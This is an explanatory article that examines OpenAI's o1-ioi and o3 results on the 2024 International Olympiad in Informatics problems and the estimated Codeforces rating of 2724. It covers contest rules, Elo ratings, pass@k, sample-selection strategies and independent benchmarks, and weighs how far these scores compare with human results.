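# OpenAI's Reasoning Models on Codeforces and at the International Olympiad in Informatics: o1-ioi, o3 and Sam Altman's Ranking Claims

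## How IOI scores and Codeforces ratings work, and which OpenAI systems were tested

In competitive programming, entrants write programs to solve algorithmic problems, and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests with time and memory limits. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025), OpenAI reported that its model o3 had reached a gold-medal score on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school students. It also estimated o3's rating on Codeforces, a website that hosts regular contests, at 2724. An earlier system, o1-ioi, had entered the 2024 IOI and scored 213 points under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. Also in February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,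 said that an internal model ranked around 50th among competitive programmers and might be first by the end of the year.

People earn medals, ratings and world ranks under particular rules. This section explains those rules first because how much of the same meaning carries over to a model depends on them.

### The Olympiad

Under the IOI's *International Olympiad in Informatics Regulations* (2024), each country sends a team of one to four contestants. They must be in secondary school, or have only recently left it, and be no older than twenty. The field is strong, but it is made up of teenagers, and the team limit excludes the fifth-best student from a very strong country.

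IOI contestants work alone on two days, with three problems and five hours each day. Each problem is worth 100 points, so a perfect score is 600. The organisers split each problem into subtasks, each with its own constraints and points. An early subtask might guarantee small inputs, so that a slow program is enough, while the last one requires an efficient algorithm for full-size inputs.

Under the IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025), a submission's score on a subtask is normally its score on the worst test case, so a program that fails a single test usually gets nothing for that subtask. The contestant keeps the best result on each subtask across all submissions. For example, if one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, and another earns 0 and 40, the contestant scores 30 + 40 = 70 for the problem, although each program scored only 40 by itself. The rules don't penalize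 wrong submissions or the time taken to submit, as long as the program arrives before the contest ends.

Contestants may make up to 50 submissions per problem, with at most one per minute for each problem until the last 15 minutes of the contest. The judge immediately returns a score for every subtask, so contestants know which parts they still have to solve, but they cannot see the tests.

When Jakub Łącki presented the rules to the team leaders in 2024, he said that contestants very rarely reach the submission cap, according to the IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2024). The same minutes record over 8,000 submissions by 370 contestants on the first day, or roughly seven per person per problem. At one a minute, making 10,000 submissions for a single problem would take almost a week.

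About half the contestants at the IOI receive medals. The gold cutoff is the highest score at which at least one twelfth of contestants receive gold, and similar rules give silver to about the next sixth and bronze to about the next quarter. The IOI 2024 results page lists 362 contestants, with cutoffs of 359.71 points for gold, 289.31 for silver and 216.97 for bronze.

Medal cutoffs depend on how hard the problems are and who competes. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that the gold cutoff rose to 438.3 in 2025 and fell to 361.12 in 2026. A score of 400 would have won gold in 2024 but not in 2025. "Gold-medal level" therefore describes a ranking against one year's students, and raw scores from different years are hard to compare.

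### Codeforces

Anyone with an account can compete on Codeforces from home. By default a round has five problems and lasts two hours, according to the formal rules posted by Mike Mirzayanov, the site's creator. A program has to pass all the tests for a problem to earn its points, because there are no subtasks like the IOI's.

Scores on Codeforces depend heavily on speed. In the site's standard scheme, the easiest problem starts at 500 points and loses 2 every minute, while the hardest starts at 2,500 and loses 10 every minute. Someone who solves the hardest problem in the final minute gets about 1,300 points. Each failed attempt takes off another 50 points, unless the program fails on the first test, which usually means a slip such as uploading the wrong file. A solved problem keeps at least 30% of its starting value, regardless of time or failed attempts.

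During a Codeforces round, the judge runs only a preliminary set of tests, called pretests, so a program that passes them may still be wrong. As the user djm03178 explains in a guide to the site, the judge reruns every surviving program on the full tests after the round, and the points become final only then. Contestants can also "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that breaks it, which earns them 100 points. Contestants who have passed the pretests must therefore decide, without knowing the final verdict, whether to move on or keep checking. IOI contestants don't face that decision because their feedback covers the full score.

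Many rounds have two divisions, with harder problems for the higher-rated participants in Division 1. In his first post on ratings, Mirzayanov set the boundary between the divisions at 1500 and then raised it to 1650, and it has changed since. Some rounds combine the divisions. Problems also have ratings, which measure their difficulty and range from 800 to 3500 in OpenAI's test set.

A participant's own rating depends only on finishing order. Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, describes the method as a generalisation of Elo, the system that chess uses, to contests with many participants. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the standard Elo formula is

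P(A finishes above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The estimated chance that one Codeforces contestant will place above another depends only on the difference between their ratings. It is 50% when the ratings are equal, about 76% for a contestant with a 200-point lead (a worked example in teaching notes from the University at Buffalo), and about 91% for one with a 400-point lead.

For a contestant rated 2724 against one rated 3000, the exponent is 276/400 = 0.69. Ten to that power is about 4.9, so the probability that the 2724-rated contestant finishes higher is 1/5.9, or about 17%. Against a contestant rated 2400, the exponent is −324/400 = −0.81, and the probability is about 87%.

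Adding these probabilities across everyone in a contest gives each contestant an expected place. Before Codeforces Round 318, for example, the user tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Petr, with a rating of 3029, had an expected place of about 10.7.

After the round, Codeforces compares each contestant's expected and actual places. If someone expected to come 16th comes 4th, the system takes the geometric mean of the two places, which is 8, finds the rating that would have predicted 8th place, and moves the person's rating halfway towards it. A further correction counteracts rating inflation. A human rating is therefore an estimate that is updated after each contest.

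Codeforces assigns each user a title based on their rating, from Newbie below 1200 to Legendary Grandmaster at 3000 and above. The table further down lists all the titles.

### Reasoning models, samples and pass@k

The OpenAI systems are reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, reported that results improved with more computation during reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computation used to produce an answer, whether through longer reasoning or more attempts.

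A sample is one attempt that produces a candidate program, whether or not anyone submits it to a judge. A single sample can involve much trial and error because OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code while it reasons. The model can test a draft on the examples in the problem statement and fix it before settling on an answer.

A model may solve a problem in some samples and fail in others. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples solves the problem. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

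In OpenAI's problem-by-problem results for o3, 116 of 1,162 samples were correct on Codeforces problem 1943A, which is rated 1300. That makes pass@1 about 10%. The chance that at least one sample is correct rises to about 65% with ten samples (1 − 0.9^10) and to more than 99% with fifty, although the model's ability is unchanged.

The next problem in that contest, 1943 B, shows how pass@k can mislead when read as a contest result. Only one of o3's 1,162 programs was correct. An entrant who could submit all of them would solve the problem, but one who submitted ten at random would solve it about 1% of the time. When submissions are limited, the result can depend a good deal on the selection strategy, the procedure that decides which samples to submit. On 1943 A, o3 ranked a correct program first among its own samples.

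Generating more samples per question and selecting among them also improved o1's results in mathematics. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers out of 15 on the AIME, an American mathematics exam, with one sample per question. It averaged 12.5 with the consensus of 64 samples, and 13.9 when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

In *FAIR*, a study of how language models are changing competitive programming, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@1 ignores the feedback human contestants use to correct themselves, while pass@k with a large k inflates success through repeated attempts that penalties for wrong submissions would discourage. The second objection applies more to Codeforces than to the IOI, where wrong submissions carry no penalty and only the cap of 50 submissions limits guessing.

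### The OpenAI systems and their dates

The contest days of IOI 2024, in Alexandria, Egypt, were 3 and 5 September, according to a post on Codeforces by ko_osaga (2024), who attended as a student coach. OpenAI's post on o1 followed on 12 September. It covered three systems that are easy to confuse:

- **o1-preview** was an early version of o1, which OpenAI made available in ChatGPT that same day.
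- **o1** was the fuller model, still a general one, with no special preparation for programming contests.
- **o1-ioi** was o1 with additional reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, in particular on writing C++, the language that the IOI requires. For the Olympiad, OpenAI's engineers added a selection strategy that they had designed by hand and tuned on problems from earlier years.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and published its results on the two contests in the February 2025 paper. Like o1, o3 is a general model, but it was trained with much more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not give it a hand-built strategy like the one o1-ioi used. OpenAI tested two slightly different early checkpoints of o3, meaning versions saved during training. One earned the Codeforces rating of 2724. The other, a later checkpoint with more recent training data, earned the gold-medal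 score on the IOI problems.

The table shows OpenAI's estimated Codeforces ratings next to the tiers that Pan and colleagues list. The baseline is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the reasoning training.

| Codeforces tier | Rating | OpenAI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie | up to 1199 | GPT-4o: 808 |
| Pupil | 1200–1399 | o1-preview: 1258 |
| Specialist | 1400–1599 | |
| Expert | 1600–1899 | o1: 1673; o1-ioi without a selection strategy: 1807 |
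| Candidate Master | 1900–2099 | o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests: 2092 |
| Master | 2100–2299 | o1-ioi with its full selection strategy: 2214 |
| International Master | 2300–2399 | |
| Grandmaster | 2400–2599 | |
| International Grandmaster | 2600–2999 | o3: 2724 |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000 and above | |

Three of the ratings are for o1-ioi. Better selection alone raised its rating by about 400 points, nearly as much as the gain from o1-preview to o1. Any rating for o1-ioi should therefore be given with the setup that produced it.

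Percentiles from the two contests also need careful comparison. With its full strategy, o1-ioi reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces, but it was in the 49th at the IOI. Most of that gap probably reflects the opponents, since Codeforces ranks a model against everyone from beginners upwards, while every human contestant at the IOI had come through a national selection. The scoring and the problems differ as well.

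These systems date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones have outperformed them. In 2026, Ficek and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA ran a specialised model on that year's IOI problems during the contest. The model took part unofficially, with the same time and submission limits as the students, and scored 535.4 points out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27.

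## o1-ioi and o3 on the IOI 2024 problems: gold with and without the submission limit

OpenAI has published four scores on the IOI 2024 problems. Two are above the gold cutoff, but the only score from the contest itself, 213, is below it.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi, in the contest | 50 | hand-built strategy | 213 |
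| o1-ioi | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
| o3, after the contest | 50 | the samples with the most test-time compute | 395.64 |

In the contest, o1-ioi missed a bronze medal by four points. Without the submission limit, it scored 362.14, which is 2.43 points above the gold cutoff. o3 scored about 36 points above the cutoff with the limit in place.

### How o1-ioi chose its 50 submissions

A system that can generate thousands of programs still has to decide which 50 to submit. Earlier contest systems had the same problem. AlphaCode, from DeepMind, generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten. OpenAI built a similar procedure for o1-ioi, which it describes in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*:

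1. OpenAI wrote a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask, leaving out the information about the other subtasks.
2. The model generated 10,000 programs for each version.
3. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and validators to check whether an input met the subtask's constraints. The system generated 256 inputs for each subtask and accepted those that passed at least 75% of the validators.
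4. The system ran the candidate programs on these inputs and put programs in the same cluster if their outputs matched on every input.
5. It rated each program using a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and any failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from that cluster.
6. It submitted up to 50 programs, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. Each time, it sent the top program from the top cluster.

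Clustering helps because correct programs should produce the same outputs, while wrong ones often fail in different ways. Wrong programs can also share a mistake, so the penalty in step 5 moves the system to another cluster when submissions from the first keep failing.

The judge's results also helped the system choose later submissions. Suppose one subtask allows only ten numbers as input and the full problem allows 100,000. Once a program solves the small version, the system has reliable answers for small inputs and can discard every candidate for the full problem that disagrees with them. But the procedure did not have the model rewrite its program after reading a result, as a contestant normally would.

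People designed all these steps. OpenAI set the weights in the scoring by random search, simulating the submission process on problems from earlier Olympiads.

OpenAI is inconsistent about how many programs o1-ioi sampled. Its description of the method and its later comparison with o3 both give 10,000 per subtask, but its account of the contest gives 10,000 per problem. The problem Mosaic had at least five subtasks, so 10,000 per subtask would mean at least 50,000 programs for that problem alone.

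In the contest, o1-ioi had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the students, and a member of the IOI's technical committee hosted a portal for its programs. But OpenAI has not said how much computing power o1-ioi used, and a question about this went unanswered under a Codeforces post by yummy, a member of OpenAI's reasoning team.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, slightly below the average contestant's total of about 221, which is the sum of the per-problem averages in the International Olympiad in Informatics' *Tasks* statistics. With random selection, o1-ioi would have scored 156 points on average, so the hand-built strategy added 57.

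### What 10,000 submissions changed

Under the official limit, the system has to identify good programs before submitting them. It has little need to do this with 10,000 submissions per problem, because the judge's hidden tests can identify them instead.

Suppose 5 programs out of 10,000 solve a subtask. If the system submits 50 at random, each correct program has a 0.5% chance of being submitted, and the chance of submitting at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^5, or about 2.5%. If the system submits all 10,000, it is certain to succeed, even though the model and its programs are the same.

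A selection strategy falls between these two. If clustering and ranking narrowed the 10,000 programs to 500 and kept all five correct ones, 50 random picks from the 500 would include a correct one about 41% of the time.

For o1-ioi, the programs behind the 362.14 show how much better selection could have been. yummy posted them soon after o1's launch and said that OpenAI had checked the scores on a mirror of the IOI, which another Codeforces user maintained. There are only ten programs, and no problem needed more than two:

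| Problem | o1-ioi with 10,000 submissions | Programs needed | Average contestant | Contestants with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nile | 100 | 1 | 68.09 | 126 |
| Message | 79.64 | 1 | 36.84 | 1 |
| Tree | 30 | 2 | 17.57 | 5 |
| Hieroglyphs | 44 | 2 | 4.60 | 2 |
| Mosaic | 37 | 2 | 59.26 | 93 |
| Sphinx | 71.5 | 2 | 34.48 | 9 |
| Total | 362.14 | 10 | 220.84 | |

A perfect selector could therefore have scored 362.14 well within the official submission limit, if the contest samples included these programs. That is 206 points more than random selection. OpenAI's strategy gained 57 of those points, a little over a quarter.

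The score of 71.5 on Sphinx combines two programs. One earned half the points on every subtask, for a total of 50. The other earned full marks on the first three subtasks, which were worth 43 points, so the combined score is 43 plus half of the remaining 57. On Mosaic, two programs scored 22 and 20, and OpenAI's appendix gives the sum as 42. But both scores include the five points for the first subtask, which the IOI counts only once. The correct figure is 37, and the overall total of 362.14 already uses it.

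o1-ioi's results were uneven compared with the students'. Its best result on Mosaic, which 93 contestants solved completely, was well below the human average, but it scored 44 on Hieroglyphs, where the average was under 5 points. A commenter on yummy's post worked out that that score would have placed fourth among the contestants on site.

The submission limit is more than a technicality, even though contestants rarely reach it. They can usually tell whether a program is worth submitting, so a higher limit would probably do little for most of them. OpenAI allowed o1-ioi more submissions on a single problem than all the contestants together made on the first day, and the relaxed limit raised its score by 149 points.

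Submitting so many programs also makes it more likely that an incorrect one will pass the tests by luck. Another commenter suspected that this had happened with the problem Message, in which a program must send data through a channel that an adversary can partly corrupt, but later accepted that the solution was correct.

The score of 362.14 is good evidence that o1-ioi could generate programs worth a gold medal, but not that it could have won one, because under the rules an entrant must also pick those programs out from the ones that fail. OpenAI disclosed this condition from the start. In its September 2024 post, it gave the score of 213 first and reported the higher score as the result with 10,000 submissions.

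Shorter accounts can easily omit the condition. *OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI* (El-Kishky, 2024), the abstract of a talk by one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the model, includes it in the phrase "with enough submissions". *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) credits OpenAI with "gold-medal performance at IOI 2024" without mentioning any condition. That fairly describes o3's later score on the problems, but the system that took part in the contest didn't win a medal.

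Alarifi and Alam's experiment shows how much the number of attempts matters. They ran GPT-5.5, a much newer OpenAI model, on Message 81 times at medium reasoning effort, with one submission per run and no feedback. It averaged about 31 points, less than the average contestant. On the same problem, o1-ioi scored 79.64, but that was its best result from 10,000 submissions.

### o3 within the limit of 50

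For o3, OpenAI dropped most of the procedure. It gave the model the original problem statement, without splitting it into subtasks, and generated 1,024 samples per problem. It then submitted the 50 that used the most test-time compute, roughly those with the longest reasoning, for a score of 395.64.

o3's result respects the submission limit, so the objection to the score of 362.14 doesn't apply. It still differs from a contest result because OpenAI ran the test after the Olympiad, when the problems and solutions were public. OpenAI reports that this checkpoint's training data ended before the Olympiad and that a search found no sign of the problems in it, but outsiders can't check either claim. OpenAI also published o1-ioi's programs and its score on each problem, but only the total score for o3.

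A search for the exact problems may miss older ones that resemble them. The IOI's minutes record that Poland saw a strong similarity between Hieroglyphs and a problem from its national Olympiad seven years earlier. Italy and Japan raised a similar objection to Mosaic, which resembled a problem on the contest site AtCoder. These similarities could help a model that had trained on the older problems, but also well-prepared students. Michal Forišek, of the IOI's scientific committee, told the team leaders that rewarding practice was not necessarily bad. Familiarity doesn't explain o1-ioi's results very well, since the model did much better than the students on Hieroglyphs and much worse on Mosaic.

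Contamination therefore seems a modest worry here, and 395.64 is reasonable evidence that o3 could reach a gold-medal score within 50 submissions.

### Did general training beat the hand-built strategy?

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* argues from these scores that large-scale reinforcement learning is enough to reach this level, and that o3 learned on its own the kind of checking that engineers had to build for o1-ioi.

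The best evidence that o3 wrote better programs than o1-ioi is that it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem, while o1-ioi scored 362.14 with 10,000. Selection was already near-perfect for o1-ioi, because the judge's tests picked out the best of its 10,000 submissions, so a better way of choosing among the same programs could not have closed the 33.5-point gap.

OpenAI reports that when it is hard to tell whether an answer is right, o3 often checks its work with a second program that tries every possibility. This program is too slow to submit but easy to get right, so o3 compares its answers with those of the faster program it wrote to solve the problem. In OpenAI's example, o3 ran both programs on random strings of up to four letters to check that their answers agreed. The test can expose wrong answers on small inputs, but it can't show whether the faster program will finish in time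 on large ones.

Competitive programmers routinely do this and call it stress testing. When someone asked in the comments on the o1-ioi programs whether the model had done it, yummy pointed to the selection strategy and added that it would be "super cool" if the AI could one day do it without human heuristics. By February 2025, OpenAI was reporting that o3 stress tested its solutions without such heuristics.

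In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Saengja, who won a bronze medal at the 2013 IOI and has coached students for it, argues that o1-ioi already had the solutions "very deep" in its weights, since it took 10,000 attempts to find them, and that further reinforcement learning brought them to the surface in o3. This is plausible, and it makes the relaxed score somewhat useful for forecasting what a better-trained model might do. But o3 scored more than o1-ioi did with 10,000 submissions, so it must have solved at least some subtasks that o1-ioi's submissions did not.

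Results from outside OpenAI also suggest that the underlying model matters most. The *Open R1* project at Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform, tested over 40 reasoning models on the same Olympiad, generating 50 programs per subtask and using a selection strategy similar to OpenAI's. None of the models scored high enough for a medal, although o1 came very close to bronze. The general o1 therefore did about as well as o1-ioi had in the contest, without the extra training and with far fewer samples. The comparison is loose, because Hugging Face may have tested a different version of o1 from the one OpenAI used to build o1-ioi.

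These results do not show that hand-built strategies are useless, because they compare a stronger model using simple selection with a weaker model using elaborate selection. OpenAI changed both the amount of reinforcement learning and the training data between o1-ioi and o3, and it has not disclosed what else was different. It had also trained o1-ioi with reinforcement learning, so that system did not rely on hand-built strategies alone.

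To separate the two effects, OpenAI would also have to run o3 with o1-ioi's procedure, but it reports no such test. A score still around 395 would suggest that the procedure adds nothing to o3, while a gain of another 50 points would suggest that hand-built selection still helps a stronger model. OpenAI also gives no score for 50 random samples from o3, so we can't tell how much o3 gained from choosing the samples with the most compute. OpenAI says that o3 "often" writes brute-force checkers, but doesn't report how often or how o3 scores without them.

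o3 still generated 1,024 programs for each problem, and people still chose the rule that picked 50 of them, though that rule was much simpler than o1-ioi's. o3's score of 395.64 therefore reflects large-scale sampling rather than a single answer to each problem.

General training was enough for o3 to reach gold on the 2024 problems, and OpenAI kept moving away from special preparation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*, the company entered the 2025 IOI with an ensemble of general-purpose models, none trained specifically for the contest. But NVIDIA's strong result in 2026 came from a specialised model, so specialised work can evidently still help.

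## How o3's Codeforces rating of 2724 was estimated, and whether it compares with a human rating

OpenAI estimated all of its models' Codeforces ratings from simulated contests, not live competition. It ran each model privately on past problems and ranked the result against those recorded for human contestants. The estimates run from 808 for GPT-4o, in the 11th percentile, to 2724 for o3, in the 99.8th. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it gave the rating as 2727.

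After o1's launch, a Codeforces user asked whether the model had competed in rated rounds, and under what username. Another user, yummy, answered that OpenAI had used a simulation to approximate a live result. Codeforces' *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024), dated two days after the launch, bars people from solving problems with AI in rated rounds, even if they take part out of competition, so OpenAI would have needed an exception to enter o3 openly.

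*Solvita* (2026), a paper on an AI system for competitive programming, describes its Codeforces figure as an estimate from particular contests, not an official account rating. The 2724 rating for o3 is the same kind of estimate.

### From twelve past contests to one rating

An appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* explains the method:

1. OpenAI took 12 top-division contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than o3's training data. They contain 102 problems.
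2. o3 generated 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them.
3. OpenAI ran up to ten of these programs on the full set of tests and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed.
4. For each solved problem, o3 received the median score of the people who had solved it with the same number of failed attempts.
5. o3's total score gave it a place in each contest.
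6. OpenAI then found the rating that made those 12 places most likely, given the ratings of the human contestants. It averaged the results so that contests with more participants would not count for more.

The last step uses the Elo formula in reverse. Suppose a contest has 10 people rated 3000 and 100 people rated 2400. Each person rated 3000 has an 83% chance of finishing above an entrant rated 2724, and each person rated 2400 has a 13.4% chance. On average, 8.3 + 13.4 = 21.7 people finish above the entrant, so the entrant's expected rank is about 23rd.

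An entrant of unknown rating who finishes 23rd most likely has a rating of about 2724. Finishing 12th would give an estimate of about 2920, and finishing 34th about 2600. In this small field, a difference of 11 places changes the estimate by between 120 and 200 points.

OpenAI reports that the method recovers human contestants' known ratings from their results. The calculation therefore seems sound, and the doubts are about the contest results OpenAI put into it.

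### What ranking the samples added

OpenAI published the number of correct samples for every problem. From those counts, one can work out how many of the 102 problems o3 would have solved on average under other ways of choosing programs:

| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1, at random | about 46 |
| 10, at random | about 62 |
| 10, chosen by the learned ranking (OpenAI's method) | 73 |
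| all 1,162 | 79 |

The ranking was very good at picking out correct programs. On problem 1916 E, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, so ten random picks would include a correct one about 5% of the time, but the ranking put a correct program first. On 1975 D, where 9 programs were correct, the fourth submission was the first correct one. The ranking failed to select a correct program for only six of the problems on which o3 had written at least one.

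The rating of 2724 therefore applies to o3 combined with a large number of samples and a second learned component that chooses among them. When o3 writes only one program per problem, it performs worse, closer to the first row of the table. OpenAI does not give a rating for that case.

### Were the problems new, and the attempts equal?

To conclude that o3 performs like a person rated 2724, one has to accept several premises:

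- The problems were new to o3.
- It had the same number of attempts as a person.
- It had a comparable amount of time.
- It had comparable resources.
- A rating means the same thing for a model as for a person.

The problems were probably new to o3. Besides relying on the dates, OpenAI searched for similar problems using embeddings, which represent texts as numbers so that a computer can find close matches. Outsiders can't repeat the search, but o3's contest results give some independent support. Older problems have had more time to leak into training data, yet o3 solved almost the same share in the first six contests (39 of 54) as in the last six (34 of 48).

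OpenAI also used a separate set of problems, mostly from Division 2, to track o3's progress during training. It built the top-division set only after o3 did very well on those problems.

The limit of ten submissions is not generous. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CODEELO*, a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, that people can keep submitting as long as a solution is worth more than the penalties. People can also use each verdict to fix their program, whereas o3's ten submissions were independent.

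o3 did have one advantage over human contestants, who see only the pretest results during a round. OpenAI checked each submission against the full tests, so o3 could go on to its next program after any failure. But this can have helped only on problems that o3 solved after a failed submission, and there were 11 of those. On the other 62, its first submission was correct. OpenAI adds that pretests in Division 1 usually catch most wrong programs.

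The comparison with human contestants is therefore roughly fair in the number of submissions, but not in the number of samples. A strong contestant may consider several ideas for a problem, but can't write 1,162 complete programs and submit the best ten.

### Time and computing power

Before OpenAI had explained its method, raoxj (December 2024) argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that speed alone might produce a rating of 2727. Codeforces problems lose value every minute, so a model that answers immediately earns points that people can't.

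raoxj worked out what such a model would need in eight recent contests. In Codeforces Round 980, a performance of 2727 took 2,532 points. A model that solved problems within the first minute could reach that by solving the first two and having a 69% chance on the third, which was rated 2400. raoxj still found this extremely impressive, but quite different from solving problems rated 2700.

OpenAI's median rule removes most of this objection, because o3 gets the points of a typical human solver regardless of its own speed. The rule may even give o3 too few points on easy problems, because in contests open to both divisions, many of the people who solve them are rated far below 2700 and take longer than a top contestant would.

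o3 also solved harder problems than raoxj's argument required. There are 11 problems rated from 2700 to 2900 in OpenAI's set, and o3 solved eight of them. The Elo formula gives a person rated 2724 about a 39% chance on a problem rated 2800.

The median rule removes the reward for speed, but it doesn't limit how many problems o3 can attempt. A person who spends an hour on one hard problem has an hour less for the rest, while o3 can work on all of them at once. OpenAI acknowledges this advantage but says only that it tried to reduce it.

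The rule also has a gap, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it sets a median when there are too few human solvers to compare with. On problem 2002 F1, for example, o3 succeeded after eight failed submissions, and few people are likely to have solved it with exactly eight failures.

In the Codeforces thread that Qingyu started about the o3 announcement, one user guessed from o3's price that it might be 40 to 100 times slower than o1-pro, and asked how it could get past the first problem in time. OpenAI later said that the samples can run in parallel, so a large enough cluster could generate and rank them in only slightly more time than the slowest sample takes. OpenAI says that using o3's actual speed under this assumption would have given it a higher rating.

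That answer depends on a very large amount of computing power, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much the test used. A rough lower estimate comes from *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with help from Olympiad medallists. In that study, one attempt at a problem cost about $0.10 with o4-mini-high, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model at its high reasoning setting. At that price, 1,162 samples would cost about $120 per problem, or roughly $1,000 for a typical contest in OpenAI's set. o3 would presumably have cost more.

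Human ratings don't account for cost either, so leaving it out is no reason to reject 2724 as a measure of contest performance. Cost matters more for what a user can expect. Several people in Qingyu's thread had paid for o1 and found it much weaker than advertised. One had seen it fail many of the second problems in Division 2 rounds, which are usually fairly easy. They were also puzzled that o1's rating was 1891 in OpenAI's new chart but had earlier been 1673, and guessed that the higher figure came from a version with more computing power.

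These complaints are anecdotes about o1, since the public couldn't use o3 yet. But they would be expected if a rating reflects many samples and a subscriber sees only one. For o3, one random sample solved 27 fewer of the 102 problems than OpenAI's full method did.

Many users in the thread wanted to see o3 in a live contest. di_z, who wrote that the claim "is not verified", proposed giving AI systems special accounts that would not affect human ratings. Under this proposal, an OpenAI engineer would enter the problem statements, submit the model's code and publish a screen recording afterwards. The test would have guaranteed new problems and a real time limit, though it would not have equalised computing power.

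### Does a rating mean the same thing for a model?

A person's rating is useful because it predicts their results on problems and in contests they haven't seen. For o3, the prediction can be badly wrong on individual problems. The model solved 1984 H, rated 3300, and 2002 G, rated 3400, though the Elo formula would give a person rated 2724 a 3.5% chance of solving the first and a 2% chance of solving the second. It failed to solve 1943 B, rated 2000, which the same person would have a more than 98% chance of solving.

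Any contestant could have such surprises over 102 problems, but o3's samples suggest that luck wasn't the main reason. About 12% of its programs were correct on each of the two very hard problems, compared with one in 1,162 on the much easier problem.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that other models were similarly uneven and that people were more consistent. o4-mini-high performed at about 2500 on problems that use segment trees, a standard data structure, but at only about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge. OpenAI left one contest out of o3's test because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. The omission may have helped o3 a little, but one contest among 13 is unlikely to have changed the rating much.

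Results also vary from contest to contest. A model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) performed at a rating above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems with eight attempts at each. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points between contests. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points.

OpenAI based the 2724 rating on 12 contests and gave no margin of error. If o3's performance varied as much as that of the models in *CODEELO*, the standard error would be about 90 to 140 points. It may well be smaller, because *CODEELO* attributes much of the variation to weak models that solve very few problems, so solving one more changes their rating a lot. Even so, the last two digits of 2724 probably carry little information.

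### What independent tests found

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. OpenAI (2025) claimed a new record on Codeforces and said it had tested all the models at high reasoning effort. A later OpenAI chart lists the released o3 at 2706 and o4-mini at 2719, both with access to tools such as code execution.

The independent ratings are lower, but none of the studies here tested o3 itself. *LiveCodeBench Pro* gave o4-mini-high a rating of 2116 with one attempt and no tools, about 600 points below OpenAI's figure. More attempts explain part of the gap. The rating for o4-mini at medium effort rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 400 or so points to tools.

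That explanation is incomplete because it compares a medium-effort model with OpenAI's high-effort result. With one attempt, high effort added 323 points. OpenAI's chart also suggests a smaller effect for tools, which added 159 points for gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, and 286 for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. These gains may overlap, so they can't be added together. Still, attempts, effort and tools could plausibly explain the whole gap without any error in OpenAI's figure.

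*CODEELO* is a useful check on the grading because a bot submitted the models' programs to Codeforces itself. It rated a version of GPT-4o at 668, compared with OpenAI's figure of 808, and rated o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, at 1578. The two GPT-4o ratings are fairly close, given that the tests used different contests and model versions, and both place it near the bottom among human competitors.

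The strongest warning about comparing such figures comes from Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*. They tested five models, including o4-mini, and changed one part of the setup at a time:

- Submitting the correct program first instead of last changed a rating by up to 394 points.
- Choosing contests from another division changed it by up to 1,122 points.
- Repeating the same test changed a model's average by up to 349 points.

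These are the largest differences found, in tests with only eight contests, so typical errors should be smaller. One model, Kimi K2, stayed within 29 points over three runs. OpenAI also avoided some of the problem by using its ranking to fix the order of submissions and by including only top-division contests. But *When Elo Lies* also cites a case from ordinary practice, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its model R1 and later reported 1530 for the same version.

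Ratings can also go out of date. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 in more recent contests, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by nearly 600 points. This may be because problem setters had begun to choose problems that AI models find difficult. Users commenting on a post by chromate00 discussed a round whose author had tested the problems against o1. A person's rating would adjust to such a change over the following contests, but o3's estimate is still based on problems from 2023 and 2024.

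On the evidence, 2724 is a reasonable estimate of how OpenAI's full setup would have placed in those 12 contests, though it could be off by 100 points or more. It is a poor guide to how well o3 would do with a single answer or on a particular kind of problem.

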